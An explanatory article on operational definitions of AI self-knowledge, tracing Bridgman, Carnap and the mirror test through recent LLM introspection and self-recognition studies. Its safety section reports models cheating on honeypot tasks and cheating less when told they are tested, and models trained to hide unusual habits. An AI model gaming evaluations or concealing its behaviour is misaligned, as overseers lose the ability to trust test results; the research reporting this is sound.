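# Operational definitions of AI self-knowledge and the danger of trivial satisfaction

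## What a test of self-knowledge in AI measures

In artificial intelligence research, self-knowledge is a system's correct information about what it is, what situation it is in, what it can do, how it behaves and what goes on inside it. Researchers look for it mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and mostly by asking them questions about themselves and marking the answers. The marking is often easy, but interpreting a good mark is much harder, because a system can answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with knowing itself.

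Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (November 2026) covered the subject for a general audience. It described an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a researcher planted "thoughts" in a model's internal workings and asked whether it noticed, which it sometimes did. The article also warned that introspection is hard to define even in humans, whom psychologists have studied for over a century. A month later, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of follow-up experiments in *LLM Introspection* and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, though nobody can yet settle the matter.

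### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software first splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which recomputes every list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. After a few layers, the list for the word "bank" may carry the information that the text is about a river. These intermediate numbers are called hidden states, or activations. The network uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. From the second generated token on, the model's input includes its own output, so it can pick up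 facts about itself by reading that output, much as an outside reader could.

In pre-training, developers adjust the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, including a great deal of writing about minds and, by now, about AI systems. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chatbot with a name and a manner, and experimenters use it to give a model an unusual habit and test whether the model can report it.

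A system prompt is text that a developer, or the business running the chatbot, places before the user's message. It often includes the model's name, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that a researcher trains to predict a label from the model's hidden states. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the hidden states and labels each input (say, "test" or "ordinary use") to produce the training data. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight, adds up the results and predicts one label if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it isn't. If the probe works on new inputs, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it.

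A model can therefore come to produce a true sentence about itself in several ways. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) doubt that introspection plays any part when GPT-4o correctly says "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", because that fact was probably in its fine-tuning data or prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which reports the experiment with planted thoughts, Lindsey (2026) makes the same point about a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The model learned that phrase in training and could use it without inspecting its own architecture.

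In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) ruled out one of these routes by omitting the system prompt. The latest Claude and OpenAI models still identified with the right family, but they did not correctly identify their tier or version, such as whether they were Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. In a normal chat window the system prompt supplies that information, so the same weights can pass or fail the same question depending on text that somebody else wrote. Training data can also push a model towards a wrong answer. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, virtually all models once identified as ChatGPT because they had no other evidence of what a real AI assistant is like.

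### Five kinds of self-knowledge

Variengien's question, "Which AI model do you think you are?", is about a fact, as are questions about who made the system, where it is running, and whether the present conversation is a test. Researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a system's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, together with its use of that knowledge. Evaluation awareness is the narrower ability to recognise a test.

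Other tests measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A tester might ask, "How likely is it that the answer you just gave is right?", over many questions and compare the stated probabilities with how often the answers are right. Testers can also study confidence without relying on what the model says about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) borrows from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence, and tests whether models use knowledge of their own states strategically.

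To test whether a model can predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues show it the start of a number sequence and ask whether the number it would give next is even or odd. They then give it the bare sequence in a separate conversation and check its prediction against the number it produces. They ask about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the words around the sequence, complete it as usual and get full marks.

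A test can ask a model to describe its learned tendencies instead of predicting its response to a particular input. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask, "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" They know the right answer because they trained the tendency into the model. One of their models, for instance, introduces errors only when a user asks it to fix spelling. To answer correctly, the model has to come up with that pattern without being given a case to work through.

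The last kind is reports of internal states. Lindsey asks a model, "Do you detect an injected thought?" In some trials, Lindsey first adds the activation pattern of a concept such as "bread" to the model's hidden states, a technique called concept injection. Whether the answer is correct depends on the hidden states, which the experimenter has set.

There is some evidence that a model can have one of these abilities without the others. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that the training did not help on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. More recently, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of the company's recent models. Yet when Variengien asked models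 to estimate their score on an index of general capability, Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, a much lighter model, gave itself. A model can evidently be good at spotting tests without having an accurate picture of its own abilities.

Researchers do not use the names for these abilities consistently. *AwarenessBench* (2026) sorts awareness into four categories by its object: the model's own cognition, the model itself, other agents, and the surroundings. It reserves "situational awareness" for the surroundings. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) uses the same term for a set of abilities that starts with the model knowing its own identity, so "Which model are you?" is a situational-awareness question under this scheme and a self-awareness question under that of *AwarenessBench*. "Metacognition" is used even more loosely, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and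 colleagues, 2026) finds no clear definition of it for language models. Some researchers mean a model's ability to judge its competence from its internal representations, and others mean little more than rereading an answer and revising it, so two papers can report opposite findings about "metacognition" and both be right.

### Why safety researchers care

Safety researchers have two conflicting reasons to measure self-knowledge. One is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing it, and a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. The goal is what Cheema calls evaluation invariance, in which the model acts the same whether or not it notices the test.

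At least one recent model seems to behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a honeypot, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and compared runs with and without a line at the top of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make it hard to interpret a test in which a model didn't cheat.

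*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models acted in safety evaluations with how they acted in comparable situations in real use. The models had lower success rates in the evaluations, although one would expect them to behave better there. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted success rates in opposite directions. So knowing what a test is for, such as checking whether the model respects warnings, may matter more than knowing that it is a test. A researcher who measures only whether models know they are being tested could miss whether they know the purpose.

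The other reason is the hope that a system that reported truthfully on itself would be easier to oversee. Binder and colleagues imagine asking a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its internal workings, and Liu and colleagues mention the same possibility. Shenoy and colleagues consider a more practical case, in which fine-tuning gives a model habits that nobody intended. An auditor's job would be far easier if the model could describe them. They train a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, to make fine-tuned models do this. They tried it on 56 models with hidden habits, all of which had also been trained not to disclose them. An automated investigator equipped with the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

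That lead is modest, and it took special training. Simply asking models about themselves looks less promising. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about themselves with their actual behaviour and concludes that the predictions mostly reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, plus a bias in the model's own favour.

Lindsey suggests that introspection might make models more transparent to their users and, more speculatively, might help them deceive. A developer who sees a high score on a test of self-knowledge may therefore start to trust what the model says about itself, or to discount its good behaviour in tests. Both would be mistakes if the score came from a line in the system prompt.

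### A program that answers perfectly

Suppose a tester asks a system for its name, its version, and the most memory it has used since it started. The following program, written in Python for Linux, answers all three questions correctly.

```python
import resource

NAME = "selfcheck"
VERSION = "1.0"

print("My name is", NAME)
print("My version is", VERSION)

usage = resource.getrusage(resource.RUSAGE_SELF)
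print("My peak memory use is", usage.ru_maxrss, "kilobytes")
```

Self-knowledge is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute that a test is supposed to measure and that nobody can observe directly. To measure it, the tester needs an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure that tests for it. Here the definition would be something like "a system has self-knowledge if it answers these three questions correctly". The code above meets this definition, but it is a trivial program, a system too simple to have the attribute in question and therefore useful for checking definitions. Trivial satisfaction is meeting a definition or passing a test without having the attribute that it was meant to pick out. It is a reason to doubt the test's construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

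The fact that a programmer typed in answers does not explain what the program is missing. The name and version were typed in, but so was the name in a chatbot's system prompt. Nobody typed in the memory figure. The program gets it from the operating system, which measures the program as it runs, so the figure would have been higher if the program had used more memory. In that respect, the third answer is better connected to the facts than a chatbot's statement that it is a transformer.

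Asking the program more than three questions may not fix the test, because a programmer could add a line of code to answer each of a thousand more, and it is hard to say how many answers would amount to self-knowledge. Requiring the program to use what it reports may not fix the test either. Another line could make the program clear its stored data whenever memory use passes a limit, and its behaviour would then depend on information about itself.

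The two systems also have different histories. Aaronson (2026) observes in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that nobody had to build self-reference into language models, apart from things like the system instructions about their role and identity. Their ability to talk about themselves was a by-product of training. In the program, self-reference is the only thing anyone built. This difference seems important, but the score doesn't reflect it if both systems give the same three answers.

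Most people who read the code will feel that something is missing, and they are probably right. The word "My" is only a string of characters, and nothing in the program connects it to the process that prints it. It is not obvious what a language model would have to do to show that its own "my" is more than that, and three correct answers are not enough to show it.

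## What operational definitions are and how they fail

The `selfcheck` program met an operational definition by printing its name, version and memory use. Scientists have argued about such definitions for a century. The idea comes largely from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on high pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges broke down, so he had to establish a succession of new measures to know what pressure he had reached.

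Albert Einstein's theory of relativity gave Bridgman another reason to worry about measurement. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, without specifying how anyone would check. Einstein specified a check using light signals, by which observers moving relative to each other can get different answers. Bridgman thought physicists could have anticipated this possibility if they had asked earlier how to check. Bridgman (1927) proposed in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

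### Length and intelligence

Bridgman's main example is length. A person measures a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting. A surveyor measures a large piece of land by sighting on distant points and calculating distances from the angles, which assumes that light travels in straight lines. Measuring the distance to a remote star requires much rougher assumptions, such as a connection between a star's brightness and its spectral type. Physicists calculate the diameter of an electron from the equations of electrodynamics, but they can't check that those equations hold at that scale without already having lengths to put into them.

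Bridgman concluded that, strictly speaking, these are different concepts with one name. Physicists can keep the name for convenience as long as the procedures agree wherever both can be used, but they should be prepared for better instruments to reveal a difference.

Psychology already had a slogan of this kind in 1923, when Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered it as a narrow starting point "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Tests of army recruits had alarmed the public by giving the average American a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring wanted people to stop treating the score as a measure of the whole mind, and pointed out that some competent army surgeons had scored low.

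He expected to learn what the scores meant by correlating them with other measures, and he would not count an animal's success in a maze as a sign of intelligence until someone had established such a correlation. The same caution would apply to a language model that does well on a questionnaire designed for people, since psychologists learned what they know about the questionnaire from people.

In 1935, the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens called for strict definitions of all psychological concepts in terms of public, repeatable operations (Verhaegh, 2020, *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*). "To experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately," he wrote. By that definition, a thermostat has experiences, because it responds differently to different temperatures.

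Psychologists who disliked introspection found the new doctrine useful. Verhaegh describes H. M. Johnson's 1930 argument about Fechner's law, γ = k log(β/b), where β is the size of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a tone, b is the threshold value and k is a constant. Psychologists commonly took γ to be the intensity of the sensation. Johnson replied that γ means only the operations that produce it. Anyone who wants to equate γ with the intensity a person reports from introspection must first specify a separate way to measure that intensity, and then compare the two. Johnson's demand for a separate measure is a good one, and it also applies to AI researchers who write operational definitions of introspection.

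### The system that nobody asks

Operational definitions often contain an "if". *Operationism*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example that a substance is an acid if blue litmus paper turns red when someone puts it in. A definition of self-knowledge in the same style would be:

> x knows its state = if someone asks x, x answers correctly.

Logicians' simplest reading of "if" is the material conditional, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. Its truth table looks like this:

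| Someone asks x | x answers correctly | If someone asks x, x answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In the last two rows nobody asks, so the conditional is true whatever the system does. (The third row would need a system that volunteers the answer.) By this definition, a brick knows its temperature if nobody has ever asked it. The brick would fail the definition as soon as someone asked, but if a developer deleted a model before anyone had asked it anything, that model would permanently count as having self-knowledge.

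The philosopher Rudolf Carnap identified this fault in 1936 in *Testability and Meaning*, which considers defining "soluble in water" as "whenever x is put into water, x dissolves". Carnap then imagines a wooden match that he burned completely the day before. Wood doesn't dissolve, so the match was not soluble, but it meets the definition because it was never put into water.

Replacing "if" with "and" doesn't help. If "x knows its state" means "someone asks x and x answers correctly", then no system knows anything about itself until someone asks. By the same reasoning, a sugar lump in a cupboard wouldn't be soluble. Carnap rejects both forms of definition because each decides all the untested cases in advance, while scientists want to leave them open until they learn more.

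In everyday speech, saying that a system has self-knowledge means that it *would* answer correctly if someone asked. This correctly rules out a brick, which wouldn't answer. But it is a claim about a test that nobody has run, and operational definitions were supposed to replace such claims with procedures and results.

Carnap's own repair is what he calls a reduction sentence:

> If someone asks x, then x knows its state if and only if x answers correctly.

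Let A stand for "someone asks x", C for "x answers correctly" and K for "x knows its state". The faulty definition is K ↔ (A → C). The reduction sentence, A → (K ↔ C), moves the test condition outside the brackets. If someone asks, x knows its state exactly when it answers correctly. If nobody asks, the reduction sentence is true whether or not x knows its state, so it doesn't settle whether x does. The faulty definition counted a brick that nobody asks as knowing its state, but the reduction sentence leaves that undecided.

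Carnap calls the cases that remain open a "region of indeterminateness", and he shows how to shrink it by adding the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so the burned match was insoluble too. A similar law for AI might be that copies of one model, running with the same system prompt and settings, either all know their version or all don't. A tester who had questioned one copy could then draw conclusions about the others. The law has to mention the system prompt because, as Variengien found, recent models without one could not correctly give their version. The law doesn't help with a new model until someone has questioned a copy of it.

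Carnap acknowledges that people discover such a law in the cases they can test and then decide to apply it to the rest. This is safe for matches, because wood behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. It is less safe for a model like Fable 5.2, because the untested cases differ from the tested ones in a way that affects its behaviour. The model cheated far less when peralice told it that it was in a benchmark.

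Carnap's reduction sentences can also produce contradictions when applied to language models. In his full version, the test happens at a particular time, but the property it tests for, such as solubility, has no date. Suppose a tester asks a model for its version on Monday and again on Tuesday. Because the software samples each token from a probability distribution, the model may be right the first time and wrong the second. The reduction sentence then implies that the model both knows and doesn't know its version. The tester can avoid the contradiction by specifying when the model knows its version, or by defining a pass as, say, 90 right answers out of 100, though nothing in the logic justifies choosing 90 over 80.

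### Empty and cheap satisfaction

The brick meets a definition of self-knowledge vacuously, because nobody ever ran the test on it. Somebody did test the `selfcheck` program, and it passed, but in a way that has little to do with self-knowledge.

A system can trivially satisfy an operational definition of self-knowledge by never making the kind of claim the definition tests. For example, a model that declines every question about itself never makes a false statement about itself. Similarly, if a concept-injection experiment counts a model as reliable when every concept it reports was injected, a program that always prints "no" passes because it reports none. The remedy is to also count the questions a model declines and the injected concepts it fails to report.

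Trivial satisfaction is a familiar problem in psychology. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, recalls a story told to undergraduates about a researcher who can't measure anger directly, and so operationally defines it as loudness of voice or blood pressure. If anger is defined as loudness, an opera singer counts as angry just by performing.

Carnap's repair doesn't solve the problem of the opera singers. When someone asks `selfcheck` for its version, it answers correctly, so the reduction sentence implies that it knows its version. The repair may even make this conclusion harder to dispute, because Carnap says that a single reduction sentence of this form is a convention with no factual content, like a definition. On that view, anyone who objects that `selfcheck` doesn't really know its version is just using "know" differently.

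A language model may have self-knowledge even if a trivial program gives the same answers on a test for it. Similarly, a child who passes an arithmetic test may understand numbers, even though a pocket calculator can pass it too. The calculator's success shows only that the score can't be used to distinguish them.

A second procedure gives the tester something to check. Carnap's example is electric current, which physicists can measure by the heat in a wire, the movement of a magnetic needle or the amount of silver that comes out of a solution. If each method has its own reduction sentence, the set as a whole makes a claim about the world. For two tests of self-knowledge the sentences would be:

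> A₁ → (K ↔ C₁)
>
> A₂ → (K ↔ C₂)

If a system takes both tests, K has to match both results, so the results have to match each other: (A₁ and A₂) → (C₁ ↔ C₂). This formula doesn't contain K. It is a prediction that any system taking both tests will pass both or fail both, and it could be false.

A model may be able to give its version with a system prompt but not without one. If both procedures test whether the model knows its version, then it both knows and doesn't know it. A researcher could resolve this contradiction by giving up one of the tests, by splitting the concept into what a model can read about itself and what it has retained from training, or by treating the weights alone and the weights plus a prompt as two different systems. Choosing among these options is a substantive decision, and a researcher who ran only the test with a system prompt would never have to make it.

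Agreement between tests isn't enough, however. Two questionnaires will agree perfectly if the system prompt contains the answers to both. A second test is most useful when it rules out a way to pass the first without self-knowledge, and designing one requires some idea of what that way is. Kvam, in *Revisiting the role operational definitions in psychological science*, complains that defining a construct by one measurement outcome leaves out theory about how the construct affects behaviour on the task. A tester would need that theory to say which ways of reaching a right answer are relevant.

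### When a procedure is wrong

Taken literally, Bridgman's slogan means that every change of procedure creates a new concept. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that concepts of length and temperature would then multiply without end. Scientists want a simple system of laws connecting a manageable number of concepts, which is impossible if each instrument defines its own concept. Concepts of self-knowledge would multiply too, with one for each wording of the question.

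I think Bridgman deserves some credit here all the same.

Bridgman asked whether measuring the length of a moving street car with a rod depends on how the person holding the rod jumps on, and he insisted that only experiment could answer. It makes no difference for street cars, but such details often matter for language models, as when Hsu and Arnesen told models what an evaluation was for. Two procedures that look nearly the same may therefore measure different things, so a researcher should check that their results agree before giving them the same name.

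A more serious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Donald Gillies, is that if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid and there is no use in asking whether it works. Every test would then have construct validity, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed in 1955.

Yet people do discover that procedures are wrong, sometimes before they have a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century potter whose kilns were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures, and he built a scale on the assumption that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. On Bridgman's strict view, this scale defined a new concept, and nobody could have called its readings wrong. But Wedgwood and his customers wanted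 to know about temperature, so he converted the scale to Fahrenheit, which put his air-furnace at 21,877 degrees.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell didn't believe Wedgwood's figures. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, yet Wedgwood put its melting point four and a half times higher than red heat. The extra fuel and draught needed to melt it couldn't account for that difference. Daniell could argue this without a thermometer because people already used "temperature" in connection with fires, fuel and melting metal, and Wedgwood's clay scale didn't fit what they knew about these.

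Similarly, `selfcheck` seems to be missing something because its three-question test doesn't match what people already associate with knowing oneself. This argument is weaker than Daniell's because chemists agreed about when silver melts, while people agree much less about what a system with self-knowledge should be able to do.

### Definitions as research tools

Bridgman backed away from the slogan. By 1938 he had admitted that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and in the 1950s he complained that he had created a Frankenstein. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that most psychologists never believed it. Feest says they were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes. An experimenter who gives such a definition is telling other researchers what will count, for now, as a sign of the phenomenon.

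Feest explained to Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, how psychologists used an operational definition in research on memory. In a priming test, an earlier experience affects how a person does on a later task, even if the person doesn't recall it. Psychologists noticed that under some conditions people did badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests. They suspected a separate kind of memory, called it implicit memory, and used the priming tests to identify it. This provisional definition let them start work before they had a developed concept of implicit memory, and Feest argues that such work can lead to new procedures and a better concept.

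This seems right as a defence of what many psychologists did, though it fits less well with some of what they wrote. Verhaegh quotes Stevens saying that a psychological concept means "nothing more" than the operations by which people observe it. The defence also works only if researchers actually revise their definitions. When developers use a benchmark to compare models from year to year, researchers are under pressure to keep the definition unchanged.

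There is another reason operational definitions may not carry over easily to AI. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control. His measure is useful for comparing one rat with another because everyone accepts that rats get hungry. It would also give a number for a stuffed rat, which can't be hungry. Researchers who study language models often don't know whether the system has the attribute they are trying to measure, so they can't rely on background knowledge as Tolman could.

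Wrong answers can mislead as well as right ones, so a more cautious definition can also fail. Carnap allows separate conditions for having a property and for lacking it, so a tester could treat a wrong answer as ruling out self-knowledge and a right answer as leaving the question open. But Shenoy and colleagues trained their models to hide their unusual habits, so a denial from one of them would be poor evidence that it had no information about the habit.

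It is more realistic to treat a test result as evidence. Its strength depends on how often systems with the attribute pass and how often systems without it pass. If those rates are 90% and 30%, a pass triples the odds that the system has the attribute, so a tester who began at even odds should now assign it a 75% probability. If systems without the attribute also pass 90% of the time, even impressive-sounding answers should leave the tester at even odds.

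Testers can't easily estimate how often systems with self-knowledge would pass a test, because no AI system is already known to have it. They can more easily investigate how often systems without self-knowledge pass, by building simple systems that plainly lack it and testing them. A language model without self-knowledge might still pass more often than these simple systems because, unlike them, it was trained on a great deal of text about AI systems.

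## Simple systems that pass tests of self-awareness

A single simple system can be enough to refute a definition of self-knowledge. The argument goes:

1. Program P meets definition D.
2. Program P lacks self-knowledge.
3. Therefore, meeting D is not sufficient for self-knowledge.

The argument is valid, because if meeting D were sufficient for self-knowledge, P would have it. But the conclusion is only that meeting D is not sufficient. As with the child and the pocket calculator, another system that meets D may still have self-knowledge, and meeting D may still be necessary for it. The hard part is finding, for a given D, a P that nearly everyone agrees has no self-knowledge.

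### From a thermometer to a lookup table

If a definition of self-knowledge requires only that a system report its own state correctly, a mercury thermometer meets it. Strictly speaking, a thermometer reports only its own temperature. People can use it to measure a room because the mercury and the room soon reach the same temperature.

Requiring the system to act on what it senses excludes few additional systems. The roboticist Winfield (2012) proposed that a minimally self-aware system is one that monitors some internal property and reacts appropriately when it changes. A refrigerator does this when it starts its compressor because its interior is too warm. Winfield deliberately made the definition this easy to satisfy, and doubted that anyone could devise a single test for every kind of self-awareness.

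A thermometer reports one number, so a tester might demand a complete self-description instead. The following Python program prints its own source code without opening the file that contains it:

```python
s = 's = {!r}\nprint(s.format(s))'
print(s.format(s))
```

Programmers call this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Its first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (written `{!r}`) where the template belongs. The second line fills the gap with a copy of the template in quotation marks and prints the result. The same trick works in English. Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with a copy of it: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

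The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, now known as the recursion theorem. For any computable function Q(x, y), there is a program e that outputs Q(e, y) on input y. So if a programmer can write software that analyses any program's text, there is also a program that performs that analysis on its own text. A complete self-description is therefore easy to produce. The quine's description is also fragile. If someone adds a comment at the end of the file, the program still prints the old version, because its output comes from the template and not from the file.

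John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought programs could be much more self-aware than people, because a programmer can give a program access to all of a machine's memory. His *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004) discusses clock interrupts, which pause a running program at regular intervals so that another program can inspect it. An operating system can use them to check whether a user is trying to access forbidden resources. McCarthy called this "a simple form of self-awareness", but added that the applications he knew of were "all trivial".

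A similar program can pass a test that sounds much more demanding, which is noticing that someone has tampered with a neural network's hidden states. The norm of a hidden state h is its length, √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²). Concept injection adds a pattern v, and the new norm follows from

> ‖h + v‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·v + ‖v‖²

If the injected vector v is as long as the activation vector h and at right angles to it, adding v increases the norm by a factor of √2, or about 41%. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm is at least 20% above its usual value would detect this injection.

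*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses a threshold rule like this to argue that accurate reports of tampering can't establish introspection. The paper compares the rule to a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms up. The bending depends on the temperature, but saying that the strip represents the temperature adds little unless something uses it that way. So that the rule fails the test, the paper suggests including cases where the norm is high without any injection, and injections that don't change the norm. A tester could produce such injections by scaling each altered state back to its original norm.

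An open-ended interview would rule out these systems, since none of them can hold a conversation, but another simple system might pass it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. At each turn, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It could discuss itself as fluently as its programmers could, even though it only looks up stored lines.

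Nobody could build Block's machine, because a table with a row for every possible message of 100 letters and spaces would need 27¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10¹⁴³, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine only to be possible in principle, since he was arguing against defining intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly. Real tests are much shorter, and a table of answers to a published one would fit on a phone.

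A lookup table is written before the conversation starts, so if a tester changes how much memory the machine is using and asks about it again, the table will give the right answer only by luck. The threshold rule would follow a change in the norm, but it can't answer any other question. A programmer could combine the two, so a good interview would include questions that nobody anticipated, about facts that have just changed.

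### The mirror test

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. In 1970, Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees several days with a mirror, anaesthetised them, and put red dye on their faces where they couldn't see it directly. After waking up, they seldom touched the marks until Gallup brought back the mirror, and then they did so often. Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues write in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (2022) that passing this mark test allows researchers to attribute mirror self-recognition to an animal "conclusively". Gallup went further and inferred that the chimpanzees had a concept of themselves. He argued in *Self recognition in primates* that thinking about oneself "presupposes a sense of identity".

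Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness* recounts that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought this was bad science and looked for a counterexample with Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza. Epstein's *On Pigeons and People* (1981) calls Gallup's criterion an operational definition of self-awareness and describes how the three got pigeons to meet it. They used food to teach each bird two habits separately. Without a mirror, it learned to find and peck blue stickers on its body. With a mirror, it learned to turn and peck the spot on the wall where a blue dot had flashed in the reflection. The training took 10 to 15 hours.

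The experimenters stuck a blue dot on each pigeon's breast and put a bib around its neck so that it couldn't see the dot by looking down. None of the three birds pecked at the dot while the mirror was covered. When the experimenters uncovered it, each bird began within seconds to bob and peck towards the place on the bib that hid the dot. One continued for more than six minutes without receiving any food. Before the test, no bird had seen a mirror while it had a dot on its body, so this behavior was a new combination of the two habits.

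Epstein saw three possible interpretations of the pigeon result: the mark test might be a poor sign of a self-concept, pigeons might have a self-concept too, or "self-concept" might not be a useful scientific category. Epstein preferred the last, which would mean discarding the construct as well as the test.

It is unclear how solid the counterexample is. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* reports that other researchers could not replicate it, and that their pigeons directed less behaviour at their own bodies when there was a mirror. The magpies touched their marks without any such training. According to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, another team later got pigeons to peck marks on themselves, but only after rewarding them for pecking marks on their bodies, which is close to training the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

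Robots make better counterexamples because their builders know how they work. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) describes a small humanoid robot whose designers gave it a learned representation of its own appearance and software for detecting the mark. Conscious Robots' *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* describes another group's small robots, which passed a version of the test about 70% of the time. The author was still reluctant to call them self-conscious.

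A minimal program for the mark test might move an arm, check whether the figure in the mirror moves at the same moment, and treat any spot on that figure as a spot on its own body. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) suggest that mirror self-recognition involves both noticing that the movements are synchronised and understanding that the reflection is oneself. They think pigeons can only notice the synchrony. The program also detects synchrony, and it then converts the spot's position in the mirror to a position on its body.

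How a robot came to pass a test of self-awareness may matter. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out that a programmer can simply write the right behaviour into a machine, and contrasts this with a robot that learned to identify its own moving parts by watching a mirror. People may be more willing to credit that robot with self-awareness, but only because they know from its history, rather than from its behaviour in front of the mirror, that nobody programmed the result.

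*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) gave the mirror test to general-purpose models that weren't designed for it. Each model processed images and text and controlled a body in a simulated room. It could see the body's colour only in a mirror, and had to walk to the cube of the same colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in about 90% of runs and Ministral 3 14B in about 10%. Gemma 4 26B looked in the mirror every time but chose the right cube in only 57% of runs.

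The models' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to what they had seen. Sonnet named a colour for its body before it had seen the mirror in 62% of runs. The researchers also removed the mirror, gave the model false information about its colour, and added other bodies to the room so that it had to work out which reflection followed its own actions. Each change rules out a shortcut. Without the other bodies, for example, a program could pass by walking to the cube that matches whatever figure it sees.

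### Picking out one's own writing

Researchers have tried to adapt the mirror test to language models by asking a model which passages it wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed three models pairs of news summaries. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used the word "self" but were careful not to claim that a model has any notion of itself. Oddly, Llama 2, a weaker model, couldn't tell its own summaries from those of the GPT models at all.

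Later that year, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found a likely reason. They asked ten models to invent questions whose answers would reveal who had written them, like a bank's security questions. Each model answered the questions and then tried to pick out its own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, much worse than guessing. It looks as if both models were choosing the better answer. The models showed much the same pattern when asked which answer they preferred.

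In this test, a model must identify who wrote a text. A strong model can do well by judging how good the text is, without recognising anything.

Other versions reward even simpler strategies. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed ten models texts written in equal numbers by those same models and asked each model, "Did you write this?" A program that always answers "no" would score 90%. The models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on those of about 500. When they had to pick the author from a list, they credited GPT or Claude models with up to 97.7% of the texts, although those models had written only 40%. Their written reasoning often associated these two families with high quality.

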